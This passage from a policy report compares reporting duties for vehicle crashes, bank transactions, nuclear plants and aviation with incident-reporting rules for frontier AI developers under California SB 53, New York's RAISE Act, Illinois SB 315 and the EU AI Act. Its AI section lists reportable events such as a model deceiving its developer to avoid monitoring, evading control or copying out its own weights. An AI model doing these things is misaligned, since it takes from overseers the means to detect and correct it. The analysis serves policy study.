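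Cruise paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine, and admitted providing a false record. It also reviewed its earlier reports and found four more that needed extra detail, all about low-speed crashes. The other consequences were more serious than the fines. California's regulators had already suspended its licence to run driverless cars, and Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had lost its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

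NHTSA's rule is better drafted than many. Its definition of a crash covers any physical impact that results, or allegedly results, in damage or injury, so companies have little to interpret. The deadline starts when a company receives information about a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified it. The deadline in California's AI law starts only at discovery.

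Companies can report late even when it is clear what triggers a report. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its crash reports had arrived months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection.

NHTSA had loosened the rule two months earlier. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days instead of one to report the worst crashes, and lets them leave out some minor ones, such as those in which another vehicle hits a driverless car and does less than $1,000 of damage. The order lasts only three years, though the agency plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. Failing to report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million, roughly 90 times what Cruise paid NHTSA.

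NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) justifies these changes by arguing that reports of "fender benders" rarely led to an investigation and that the extra paperwork took effort away from serious crashes. NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses for the same reason. The FDA made a similar case for its summary reports, but NHTSA's is stronger because every serious crash is still reportable.

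The decision to stop requiring monthly reports from companies with no crashes is harder to defend. Under the old rule, a company that sent nothing was breaking the rule. Now NHTSA cannot tell a company with no crashes from one that is not reporting them, just as the State Department cannot tell which agencies have ignored its monthly request. Consumer Reports (2025), which had urged the government to keep the programme, said that the new order did not meaningfully address underreporting.

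### Why banks report too much

Since 1996, American banks have had to report transactions of $5,000 or more that they suspect involve crime. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, normally within 30 days. Banks report a great deal, even though "suspicious" is as open to argument as "hostilities" and they could have used that vagueness to report very little. They filed about 62,000 reports in 1996, and FinCEN received about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Part of the increase comes from other businesses that now have the same duty, and part from the growth of online fraud.

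Much of the rest comes from the penalties, which all encourage reporting. A bank that misses a money launderer risks a large fine. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to failures in its controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion. A bank that reports an innocent customer loses only some staff time, because the law protects it from being sued over the report and forbids it to tell the customer. A compliance officer who is unsure will therefore file a report, a habit known in the industry as defensive filing.

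The economist Előd Takáts analysed the consequences in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank has some idea of how suspicious each transaction is and reports those above a certain threshold. When fines rise, the bank lowers the threshold. This helps at first, but past a certain point each extra report makes the others less useful, and if the bank reported everything, investigators would learn nothing from its reports.

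Suppose a bank files 100 reports a month, 20 of which concern real money laundering, and investigators have time to examine all 100. After a competitor receives a large fine, the bank files 1,000 reports a month, 25 of which concern real money laundering. If investigators can still examine only 100 reports and can't tell which are strongest, they will find two or three real cases instead of 20. Takáts proposed lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

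People disagree about how well this describes the real system. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed its members in 2018 and found that law enforcement had followed up on a median of about 4% of their reports. That figure does not count the times investigators search the database for names that come up later in a case. GAO surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that more than 72% of their staff had used reports from banks between 2015 and 2018. Even so, regulators accept that there is a problem, and in October 2025 they told banks that they did not have to document each decision not to file a report.

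### Nuclear plants and the inspectors who work there

The operator of an American nuclear reactor must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within an hour if it declares an emergency, and within four or eight hours about a list of less serious events. It must send a written report on many of these events within 60 days. Most of the triggers are physical events or breaches of written limits, such as an automatic shutdown or a period when the plant ran outside the conditions of its licence. Others need more judgement, such as a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working. None requires that anyone was harmed, so the rule covers near misses.

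The NRC also stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant. They have offices on site, may go unannounced wherever employees can, and review the plant's internal log of problems every day. An operator deciding whether an event is reportable knows that an inspector may already have read about it. Operators also risk fairly little by being honest, since the NRC normally records a minor violation without a fine when the plant finds and fixes it itself.

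Reactor operators filed more than 2,000 written reports a year in the mid-1980s and file a few hundred now. Other evidence suggests that the plants became more reliable, so the fall need not mean that operators became less candid. Unplanned automatic shutdowns also fell, from several a year at each reactor to fewer than one, and these are hard to hide because the power station suddenly stops supplying the grid.

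The system has failed badly at least once. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor. Only a lining about one centimetre thick was holding back the high-pressure coolant. The damage had grown over several years without the resident inspectors on site catching it. In autumn 2001 the operator, FirstEnergy, had given the NRC misleading information about its past inspections of the lid, which helped it postpone a shutdown. It later paid a fine of $5.45 million to the NRC and $28 million to settle a criminal case.

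An earlier event at Davis-Besse exposed a different weakness. In September 1977 a relief valve there stuck open, and misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time and the NRC learned of the event, but nobody made sure other plants understood it. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted. The NRC then created an office to analyse reports from all plants, and the industry set up its own body to inspect its members and share what they learned.

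### Immunity for pilots and controllers

Aviation's best-known reporting system also began with a warning that stayed within one airline. In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood their instructions, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

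The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by asking pilots to report their errors, but few wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it gave the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA removes identifying details before it analyses the reports. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, provided that they have not been found in violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation, and the immunity does not cover crimes or accidents.

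NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Because they are voluntary, they can't be used to measure how often any kind of error happens. Airlines must also notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. Investigators can check what they are told against flight recorders, radar and air traffic control recordings.

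Denmark provides the best evidence that immunity itself makes a difference. Until 2001 Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes risked punishment, and they filed about 15 reports a year. Parliament then passed a law that made reporting compulsory, protected those who reported from punishment and made it an offence to identify them. Controllers filed more than 900 reports in the following year. The danger had not risen sixtyfold, so controllers must previously have left nearly all such events unreported. As with the EPA's amnesty, several things changed at once, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase came from immunity rather than confidentiality or the new legal duty.

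Immunity for individuals does less to make manufacturers report. In 2017 Boeing discovered that, on most of its new 737 MAX aircraft, the alert meant to warn pilots when two sensors measuring the angle of the nose disagreed did not work. Boeing decided that the fault did not affect safety and planned to fix it in a later software update. It told the FAA only after a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. That accident began with a faulty sensor of this kind. The chemical makers had reasoned similarly about their animal studies. Each company judged the risk low and so did not give the regulator the chance to reach a different conclusion.

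Good reporting can also be wasted. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The FAA already had the data in which investigators later found more than 15,000 occasions, in just over three years, when helicopters and airliners had come too close to each other there, including 85 that were especially dangerous.

### What the sturdier duties have in common

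| Duty | Who else might reveal an unreported event | What an honest report can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical risks | Almost nobody, unless someone sues | Penalties for past silence; lost sales |
| Device failures | Doctors and patients, who often see only one case | Recalls and lawsuits |
| Automated vehicle crashes | Police, witnesses and journalists | Suspension, recalls and lawsuits |
| Suspicious transactions | Bank examiners and criminal investigators | Almost nothing |
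| Nuclear plant events | Resident inspectors | Usually little, if the plant fixes the fault |
| Aviation errors | Controllers, other crews and recorders | Usually no penalty for an honest mistake |

Nuclear plants and aviation staff are more likely than a chemical maker to be caught if they stay silent, and less likely to suffer if they speak up. Several of the weaker cases suggest that outside scrutiny matters. BD searched its service records after an inspection, and the EPA learned about DuPont's blood tests through a lawsuit. But these are individual cases, and nobody has run a controlled comparison of plants with and without resident inspectors.

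The evidence for leniency is somewhat better, because the EPA's amnesty and the Danish law each allow a before-and-after comparison. But a company that expects another amnesty can wait for it instead of reporting, which is presumably why the EPA called its offer a one-time programme.

Heavy penalties have a mixed record when used alone. They get banks to report, but a bank can satisfy the law by reporting almost everything. A chemical or device maker cannot protect itself so easily, since one honest report may lead to a recall.

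Part of the difference may come from the industries themselves rather than from how legislators wrote the rules. An accident at one nuclear plant can turn the public against all of them, so each operator has a reason to want its competitors' faults reported, whereas a chemical maker loses little when a competitor hides a study. Nuclear plants are also few enough to watch closely. The United States has fewer than 60 sites with working reactors, while Everhart and colleagues counted 3,028 medical device manufacturers in their data, too many for the FDA to station two inspectors at each.

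## Why do these duties wear down?

Presidents, chemical makers and a robotaxi company have all avoided honest reporting in much the same ways. Most of these methods are legal, or at least arguably so, which is one reason the duties wore down slowly and seldom ended in an open refusal to report.

### Seven mechanisms

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the trigger narrowly | The reporter adopts a definition that covers fewer events | In 1975 government lawyers limited "hostilities" to units actively exchanging fire |
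| Relabelling | The reporter describes an event as something outside the trigger | The Defense Department called secret scouting "operational preparation of the environment" |
| Stretching the clock | The reporter starts the deadline late or reads a vague one generously | Reagan's lawyers took "timely" to allow silence until disclosure could no longer hurt the operation |
| Shrinking the audience | The reporter tells fewer people, or people who cannot act | Bush briefed a few members of Congress on warrantless surveillance and barred them from consulting staff |
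| Thinning the content | The report arrives but contains little | In 68 of 105 war letters, presidents wrote in effect that forces would leave when the mission was done |
| Flooding the recipient | The reporter sends so many reports that the important ones are hard to find | Banks report customers whom they barely suspect |
| Building precedent | A reading that nobody challenges becomes the basis for a wider one | Officials defended the 2025 boat strikes with part of the argument made over Libya in 2011 |

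A narrow reading of a word in the duty exempts a whole class of events from notification at once. An overseer who hears of the new definition can dispute it without knowing about any particular event. Relabelling keeps the definition but changes the description of one event, so an overseer has to find out what happened before disputing it.

Flooding needs no bad faith at all, as the banks' defensive filing shows.

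Precedent makes the other mechanisms permanent. Lawyers who argue that long practice has settled what a president may do usually look for evidence that the president acted and did not just claim a power, that Congress knew, and that Congress let it pass. Notifying Congress establishes that it knew. A president who reports each air strike gives Congress the means to object, but if Congress does nothing, the letter becomes evidence that it accepted the strike. In 2011 the Justice Department cited earlier uses of force, and Congress's acquiescence in them, to support the president's authority to bomb Libya. Chachko (2025), in *History and the Separation of Powers*, discusses a book in which the law professor Curtis Bradley uses historical case studies to show that sustained practice has redefined the powers of both branches.

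Silence from Congress is weak evidence of agreement, though. Members who object may see no point in trying to overrule a president who can veto the attempt, and each member gains little personally from defending the powers of a body of 535 people.

Something similar can happen to a regulator. Because the EPA had gone years without challenging chemical makers, they could complain that it had changed its interpretation, even though for much of that time it had not known what they were withholding.

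### When silence pays

A reporter who is deciding whether to send a report can compare two costs. Let R be the cost of reporting, including lost sales, a recall, or a vote that ends an operation. Silence costs nothing unless somebody finds out. Let p be the chance of that, F the fine, and L the other losses that would follow discovery. On average, silence costs p(F + L), so it pays when

R > p(F + L)

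Suppose an honest report would cost a company $50 million and the fine for not sending one is $1 million. If the company is certain that the regulator will find out, silence is still cheaper unless the other losses from being caught exceed $49 million. If the chance of discovery is one in five, the fine and other losses together must exceed $250 million before reporting is cheaper on average, so the other losses must exceed $249 million. Doubling the fine would lower that figure by only $1 million.

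Those other losses would often be large, because discovery usually brings the recall or the lost sales that the company was trying to avoid. If the company loses the same $50 million on discovery, plus the fine, it loses $51 million in total, so silence still pays unless the chance of discovery is above 98%. If people also punish the concealment itself, and broken trust adds another $100 million in losses, silence stops paying once the chance of discovery passes about 33%. Cruise paid $2 million in fines, but losing its licence and its regulators' confidence cost it far more.

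A company can gain by staying silent even if it is sure the truth will eventually come out, because a later loss costs less in today's money. At 5% interest, a $51 million loss twenty years from now is equivalent to about $19 million today. DuPont kept its blood tests from the EPA for about twenty years.

Much of the cost of reporting depends on what the recipient does next. A regulator files away a report of a minor fault but might stop sales after a report of a serious danger. Suppose reporting a minor fault costs $100,000, the fine for silence is $1 million, and the chance of discovery is one in five. Silence costs $200,000 on average, so the company reports. If the company finds a serious fault just before a product launch and reporting it would cost $50 million, it stays silent unless something else has changed. The regulator would then receive regular reports of minor faults but miss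 the report it most needed, and the company's compliance record would look excellent. The Iran-Contra committees found the same incentive in the White House, where staff had feared that the arms sales would outrage Congress.

A serious event may increase the pressure to stay silent, but it may also be harder to hide and more damaging if it comes out later. Presidents can't conceal a bombing campaign, and a driverless car that injures someone on a city street leaves witnesses. A duty is most likely to fail when reporting becomes more damaging to whoever must report, but discovery becomes no more likely. That is much more likely to be true of a laboratory result that a dozen employees have seen than of a war.

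The same comparison helps to explain some of the government cases, although governments rarely face fines. A president loses little by sending a war letter that concedes nothing about the 60-day clock. A covert action is less likely to be discovered, and reporting it may end the programme. Reporting a routine trade agreement takes a government lawyer perhaps an hour, but for decades a missing report had no consequences, since nobody was likely to notice. Even that small effort can lead a busy office to neglect the duty without anyone deciding to resist it.

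The model leaves out a lot. It treats an organisation as one person, but the engineer who finds a fault doesn't pay for the recall. Some people report because they think they should, and South Africa reported the Omicron variant although it could expect other countries to stop flights. The model is most useful for comparing duties and for showing how little effect a small fine has when reporting causes large losses.

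### Confession, silence and not looking

Economists have studied parts of this problem in more detail, including how to reward people who report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models an authority that examines people at random and fines those who have done something harmful. Anybody may confess before being examined and pay a smaller, certain penalty. People confess if that penalty is no more than the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. With a $1 million fine and a 10% chance, the penalty for confessing should be $100,000 or slightly less. This doesn't make the harmful act more attractive, because people expect to pay about the same amount whether or not they confess. The authority saves money because it doesn't need to examine people who have already confessed.

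The less likely people are to be caught, the more lenient the authority has to be to get them to report. At a 2% chance of discovery, it must forgive 98% of the fine. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small, even where offenders had a good chance of escaping punishment. They also noted that some people underestimate the risk or don't know they have done anything reportable, while others know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. This last group matters most for secret information, because a company that has kept a test result to a few employees can judge its chance of being caught better than any regulator can.

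Their paper also puts a limit on how many reports are worth collecting. Suppose the authority examines one person in ten, at $10,000 per examination. Each confession then saves it $1,000 on average. But nine times out of ten, the confession comes from someone the authority would never have examined, so processing it is an added expense. If processing costs $2,000, that adds $1,800 on average, and the authority would do better without the confessions. With these numbers, self-reporting saves money only if processing costs less than about $1,100. The overloaded investigators who read banks' reports face a similar problem, although those reports are about customers and not the banks' own offences.

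Unlike most notification duties, this model involves a person confessing to an offence, so the authority controls the consequences of confessing. A chemical company that finds tumours in rats may not have committed any offence, and it fears losing customers rather than being punished. Waiving a $1 million fine does little to offset a $50 million loss of sales. Leniency should therefore work best for reporters whose main fear is the penalty, such as a pilot who might lose a licence.

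Other researchers have asked why outsiders don't assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that this assumption could push companies to disclose everything. Suppose buyers know that every company has tested its product, and companies can prove their results at no cost. If all the companies with below-average results stay silent, buyers will treat each of them as the average of that group. The company with the best results in the group can do better by publishing them. Once it does, the average of the rest falls, so the next best publishes too, and so on until only the worst is left.

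Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not damage the business. The influential one is that outsiders may not know whether managers have the information, so a company with bad news can pass as one with no news. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, reproduce a formula from later work on this idea that gives the point below which companies stay silent.

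Suppose 1,000 companies have products that would score between 0 and 100 on a safety test, with every score equally likely. If 500 haven't run the test, the formula puts the cut-off at about 41. About 207 of the tested companies scored below that and stay silent, and their average is about 21. The untested companies would average 50. The two groups together average about 41, so a company that scored 35 gains by staying silent. If only 100 companies are untested, the cut-off falls to 24. If everybody knows that all of them have run the test, no company can gain by staying silent.

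This theory is about voluntary disclosure, whereas a notification duty is supposed to make silence illegal. But a regulator that receives no report, like the buyers, can't tell whether the company found nothing, didn't look, or is breaking the law. A company can still hide what it found unless the regulator can find out what it knew.

Bertomeu and colleagues also describe two conditions under which companies disclose bad news. If disclosure costs companies different amounts, and only they know how much, some will publish bad news, and a large share of the earnings forecasts that managers volunteer are negative surprises. Every company can also end up disclosing, even when disclosure is costly, if disastrous results are common enough that investors mark silent companies down heavily. However, this evidence comes from financial markets, where investors factor silence into share prices every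 day, whereas a regulator that receives no report usually does nothing.

A company can also avoid having anything to report by not looking for it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) examines this problem. Suppose a test costs $10 million and has an even chance of showing that a product is safe. The company earns $100 million if buyers know the product is safe, $40 million if they know it is dangerous, and $65 million if they know only the average risk.

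If the company must publish whatever it finds, testing brings in $70 million on average. That is only $5 million more than it would earn without testing, which is less than the test costs, so it doesn't test. If it may withhold a bad result, it earns whatever silent companies earn. Suppose that is $55 million, because buyers suspect some of them of hiding bad results. Testing now brings in $77.5 million on average, $22.5 million more than not testing, which easily covers the cost. Voluntary disclosure makes testing more attractive partly because a company can hide a bad result, and partly because a company that doesn't test now earns less.

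More testing under voluntary disclosure does not always benefit the public, because companies can hide bad results. Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure could be better, with no simple rule for predicting which. In their basic model, the choice makes no difference if companies must compensate everybody they harm, whether or not they were careless, because buyers then have no reason to care about the risk. A government could also avoid the problem by ordering exactly the right tests, but regulators seldom know enough to do this. When the paper appeared, American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one.

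The paper is about consumers, and its argument applies to regulators only if a regulator's learning of a bad result hurts the company, which it usually does. Chemical makers told the EPA that heavy penalties made it dangerous to search their own files. An intelligence agency whose 14 days begin at its "final determination" has a similar reason to leave the question undecided. These results conflict with the simplest advice from R > p(F + L), which is to raise the fine. A higher fine gives a company that already knows about a danger more reason to report it, but it also gives companies more reason to avoid finding out.

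### Five rival explanations

Presidents say that the Constitution gives them powers Congress cannot limit by statute. This claim best explains why they resist deadlines such as the 60-day limit on hostilities, a fixed time for notice of covert action, and the 30-day wait before dismissing an inspector general. It fits less well with the many war letters they have sent, or with the executive branch's inconsistency about whether the 60-day limit is constitutional. It also doesn't explain why some companies, which have no such powers to defend, have been just as silent.

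Party loyalty better explains why Congress lets presidents ignore these duties. In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes challenged the traditional view that each branch of government naturally guards its own powers against the others, according to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*. A legislator's party usually predicts their position on a presidential action better than membership of Congress does. This fits Congress's muted reaction to the dismissal of 17 inspectors general in 2025, when the president's party controlled both chambers.

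Party loyalty doesn't explain Congress's inaction on Libya. In 2011 the opposing party controlled the House, which still refused to cut off money for the operation. Congress has also neglected executive agreements under presidents of both parties. Part of the explanation is that the two branches are organised differently. The executive has an office of lawyers that watches for congressional intrusions on presidential power, while House and Senate lawyers mostly defend laws after they are challenged in court.

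The need for secrecy is real, and it best explains Carter's silence about the six Americans hiding in Tehran. It explains much less of Iran-Contra or the four years of narrow briefings about surveillance. It does not fit the missing reports on executive agreements, which were unclassified and went unreported less often in defence than in finance and trade. Companies have trade secrets to protect, but a regulator can often keep a report confidential, so trade secrecy is a better argument against publishing reports than against notifying the regulator.

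Weak drafting clearly helped erode these duties. The terms "hostilities" and "timely" left lawyers room for interpretation, and until 2023 the executive branch read the Case-Zablocki Act as not applying to nonbinding agreements. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, assembled two databases containing more than 3,000 such agreements.

Vague wording makes it easier for reporters to do what they already have a reason to do, so it can lead to too many reports or too few. Banks report too much because they fear the penalty for missing a criminal. A president deciding whether to report "hostilities" has an equally vague trigger, but has a reason to report too little because he fears the consequences of admitting to a war. Clear wording doesn't guarantee compliance either. The requirement to give 30 days' notice before dismissing an inspector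 general left almost nothing to interpret, and the White House still didn't give the notice.

Neglect explains the record on executive agreements better than any of the other causes. Hathaway and colleagues blamed disorganisation, too few resources and outdated rules. Officials at seven agencies gave GAO similar explanations, citing errors, staff turnover and waits for signed paper copies from foreign governments. The State Department's database did not record which agency had made an agreement or when that agency had sent it in, so the department couldn't easily see which agencies were late.

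Neglect can produce the same thin reports as evasion. For nonbinding instruments, the department gave Congress one blanket paragraph about the president's constitutional powers, which covered every instrument unless the department indicated otherwise. GAO found that this happened because the department's monthly request to agencies had never asked for a legal basis, though a reader might suspect the department of avoiding the question. Neglect does not explain Reagan's written order to keep the arms sales from Congress, the two-sentence emails that dismissed the inspectors general, or the care presidents took for decades to avoid citing section 4(a)(1).

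None of the five explains all the cases. In cases of both neglect and resistance, reporters faced few consequences for staying silent, and this seems to matter more than their motives. Neglect and resistance are still different problems, because an understaffed office may improve with more staff, while a president determined not to report will not.

For executive agreements, the law librarian's separate collection helped researchers tell the two apart. Nobody has a comparable list of the studies in chemical makers' files or the faults that device makers never reported, so the companies' motives for not reporting them are much harder to establish.

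## What must AI developers report today?

Companies that train frontier models now have notification duties. The European Union's AI Act has required incident reports from the largest developers since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Under all four laws, developers must report incidents to officials within days, but they mostly disclose what their models can do in documents that they publish at release or file on a schedule.

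### Incidents in California

SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident are theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk. Under the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic only if it meets the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage described earlier and the model also does one of three things. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act with no meaningful human supervision in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. If a criminal closely directs a model through a cyberattack that does $2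 billion in damage, the attack probably falls outside the definition. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

A developer that warns the police or another authority of imminent danger within 24 hours must still send the Office of Emergency Services its ordinary report within 15 days, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained. That report needs only the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause or describe what it has done to prevent a repeat.

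Although the reports are exempt from the public records law, the attorney general or the Office may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Only a few companies train models this large, so the first anonymised totals, due from 1 January 2027, may be too small to reveal much.

The $1 million penalty applies only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty section doesn't cover them.

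SB 53's whistleblower provisions define "critical safety incident" more widely than its reporting rules do. The wider definition includes weight theft that only damages property, and it covers general-purpose models below the computing threshold. It only helps determine which employees the law protects, and does not add to what a developer must report.

### Capabilities in California

Large developers set their own capability thresholds in published frameworks, which they must follow. They must also publish a risk summary with each new frontier model and state in it how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

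The confidential summaries of risk from internal use are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies itself.

None of these duties requires a developer to tell anybody promptly that a model has acquired a dangerous capability. Suppose a developer sends its summary on 31 March, and a test on 1 April shows that an unreleased model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. Nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't deceived anyone, so there is no incident to report. The state might not learn of the result until the end of June, or later if the developer has chosen a longer schedule. If the developer never assesses the risk of using that model internally, there may be no summary to send.

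### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the two laws have the same computing threshold, cover the same four kinds of critical safety incident and require the same four items in a report.

The deadline differs under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which gives a developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Because of the second starting point, a developer can't extend its deadline by putting off a formal conclusion. American intelligence agencies still can, since their 14 days run only from a "final determination". However, a developer that never investigates may not learn enough to trigger the 72-hour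 deadline.

New York also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to add to the duty. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. It must also agree to any alternative schedule for internal-use summaries. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to some of the definitions each year, and the legislature has to enact them.

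Large developers will pay for the New York office in proportionate shares. They must file a statement naming their owners and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The first public summary is due in 2028. Unlike California's law, the act has no whistleblower protections.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that Illinois passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, the bill requires developers to report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred.

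Illinois was the first state to require outside audits, which start on 1 January 2028. Each year a large developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether it complies with the law's framework requirements. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. A developer's framework has to cover how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor might find an incident that the developer should have reported. These audits are the closest any of the state laws comes to independent detection. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who only visits, while inspectors work at nuclear plants all year.

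### The European Union

The EU's duty covers more models than the American laws do. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". They must also report possible corrective measures, which the American laws don't require.

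A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death can be enough, but under the state laws a death counts only if it results from someone stealing or tampering with the model's weights, a loss of control, or a catastrophic risk with far more victims.

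The Act sets no deadline in days, but a Code of Practice published in July 2025 does. Companies that sign it promise a first report within:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying out its own
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

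The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused and must show by other means that it complies.

The Code covers stolen weights, which fills a gap in the American laws, though theft alone doesn't clearly fit the Act's definition of a serious incident. The state laws are broader in one respect. If a model deceives its developer and nobody is harmed, that can be a critical safety incident in California but isn't obviously a serious incident in Europe.

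Europe also asks for more information about capabilities. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the criteria for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. A model is presumed to meet them if its training used enough computing power. That is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but it can bring the model to the regulator's attention before release. Companies that signed the Code also give the AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market, including their risk assessment and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. It is less clear how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Its duties are written mainly for models on the EU market, although according to its preamble, models with systemic risk should always be covered.

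The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

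### The four regimes compared

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
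| Incident trigger | Critical safety incident | Same | Same | Serious incident |
| Clock for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Capabilities and risk | Published framework and release reports; internal-use summaries every three months | Same, but the state must agree to any other schedule for summaries | Same as New York, plus yearly audits | Notice of systemic-risk models; model reports under the Code |
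| First public summary | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | No fixed date |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

From January, a developer covered by all three state laws will normally have to meet the 72-hour deadline. The laws have almost identical triggers and required items, so one short document could probably satisfy all three.

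### How the American triggers narrowed

Earlier versions of the California and New York laws would have covered many more events. Under California's vetoed SB 1047, a developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any "artificial intelligence safety incident". The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) defines this as an incident that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on infrastructure. It could involve a model acting on its own, stolen or escaped weights, a critical failure of controls, or unauthorised use that caused or materially enabled such harm.

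New York's legislature used almost the same list in its first version of the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and on 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the text with California's definitions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the amended act as more in line with California's law, but with marked differences such as the 72-hour deadline.

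California's SB 53 was narrowed before it became law. The July 2025 version covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights and any deception of the developer outside a test designed to elicit it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", whereas the final law requires the harm to come from a single incident.

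The table applies these definitions to four invented events in which nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged.

| Event | SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | SB 53 in July 2025 | The three state laws as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | Reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
| A model does something dangerous that no user asked for | Reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
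| A key safeguard fails | Reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

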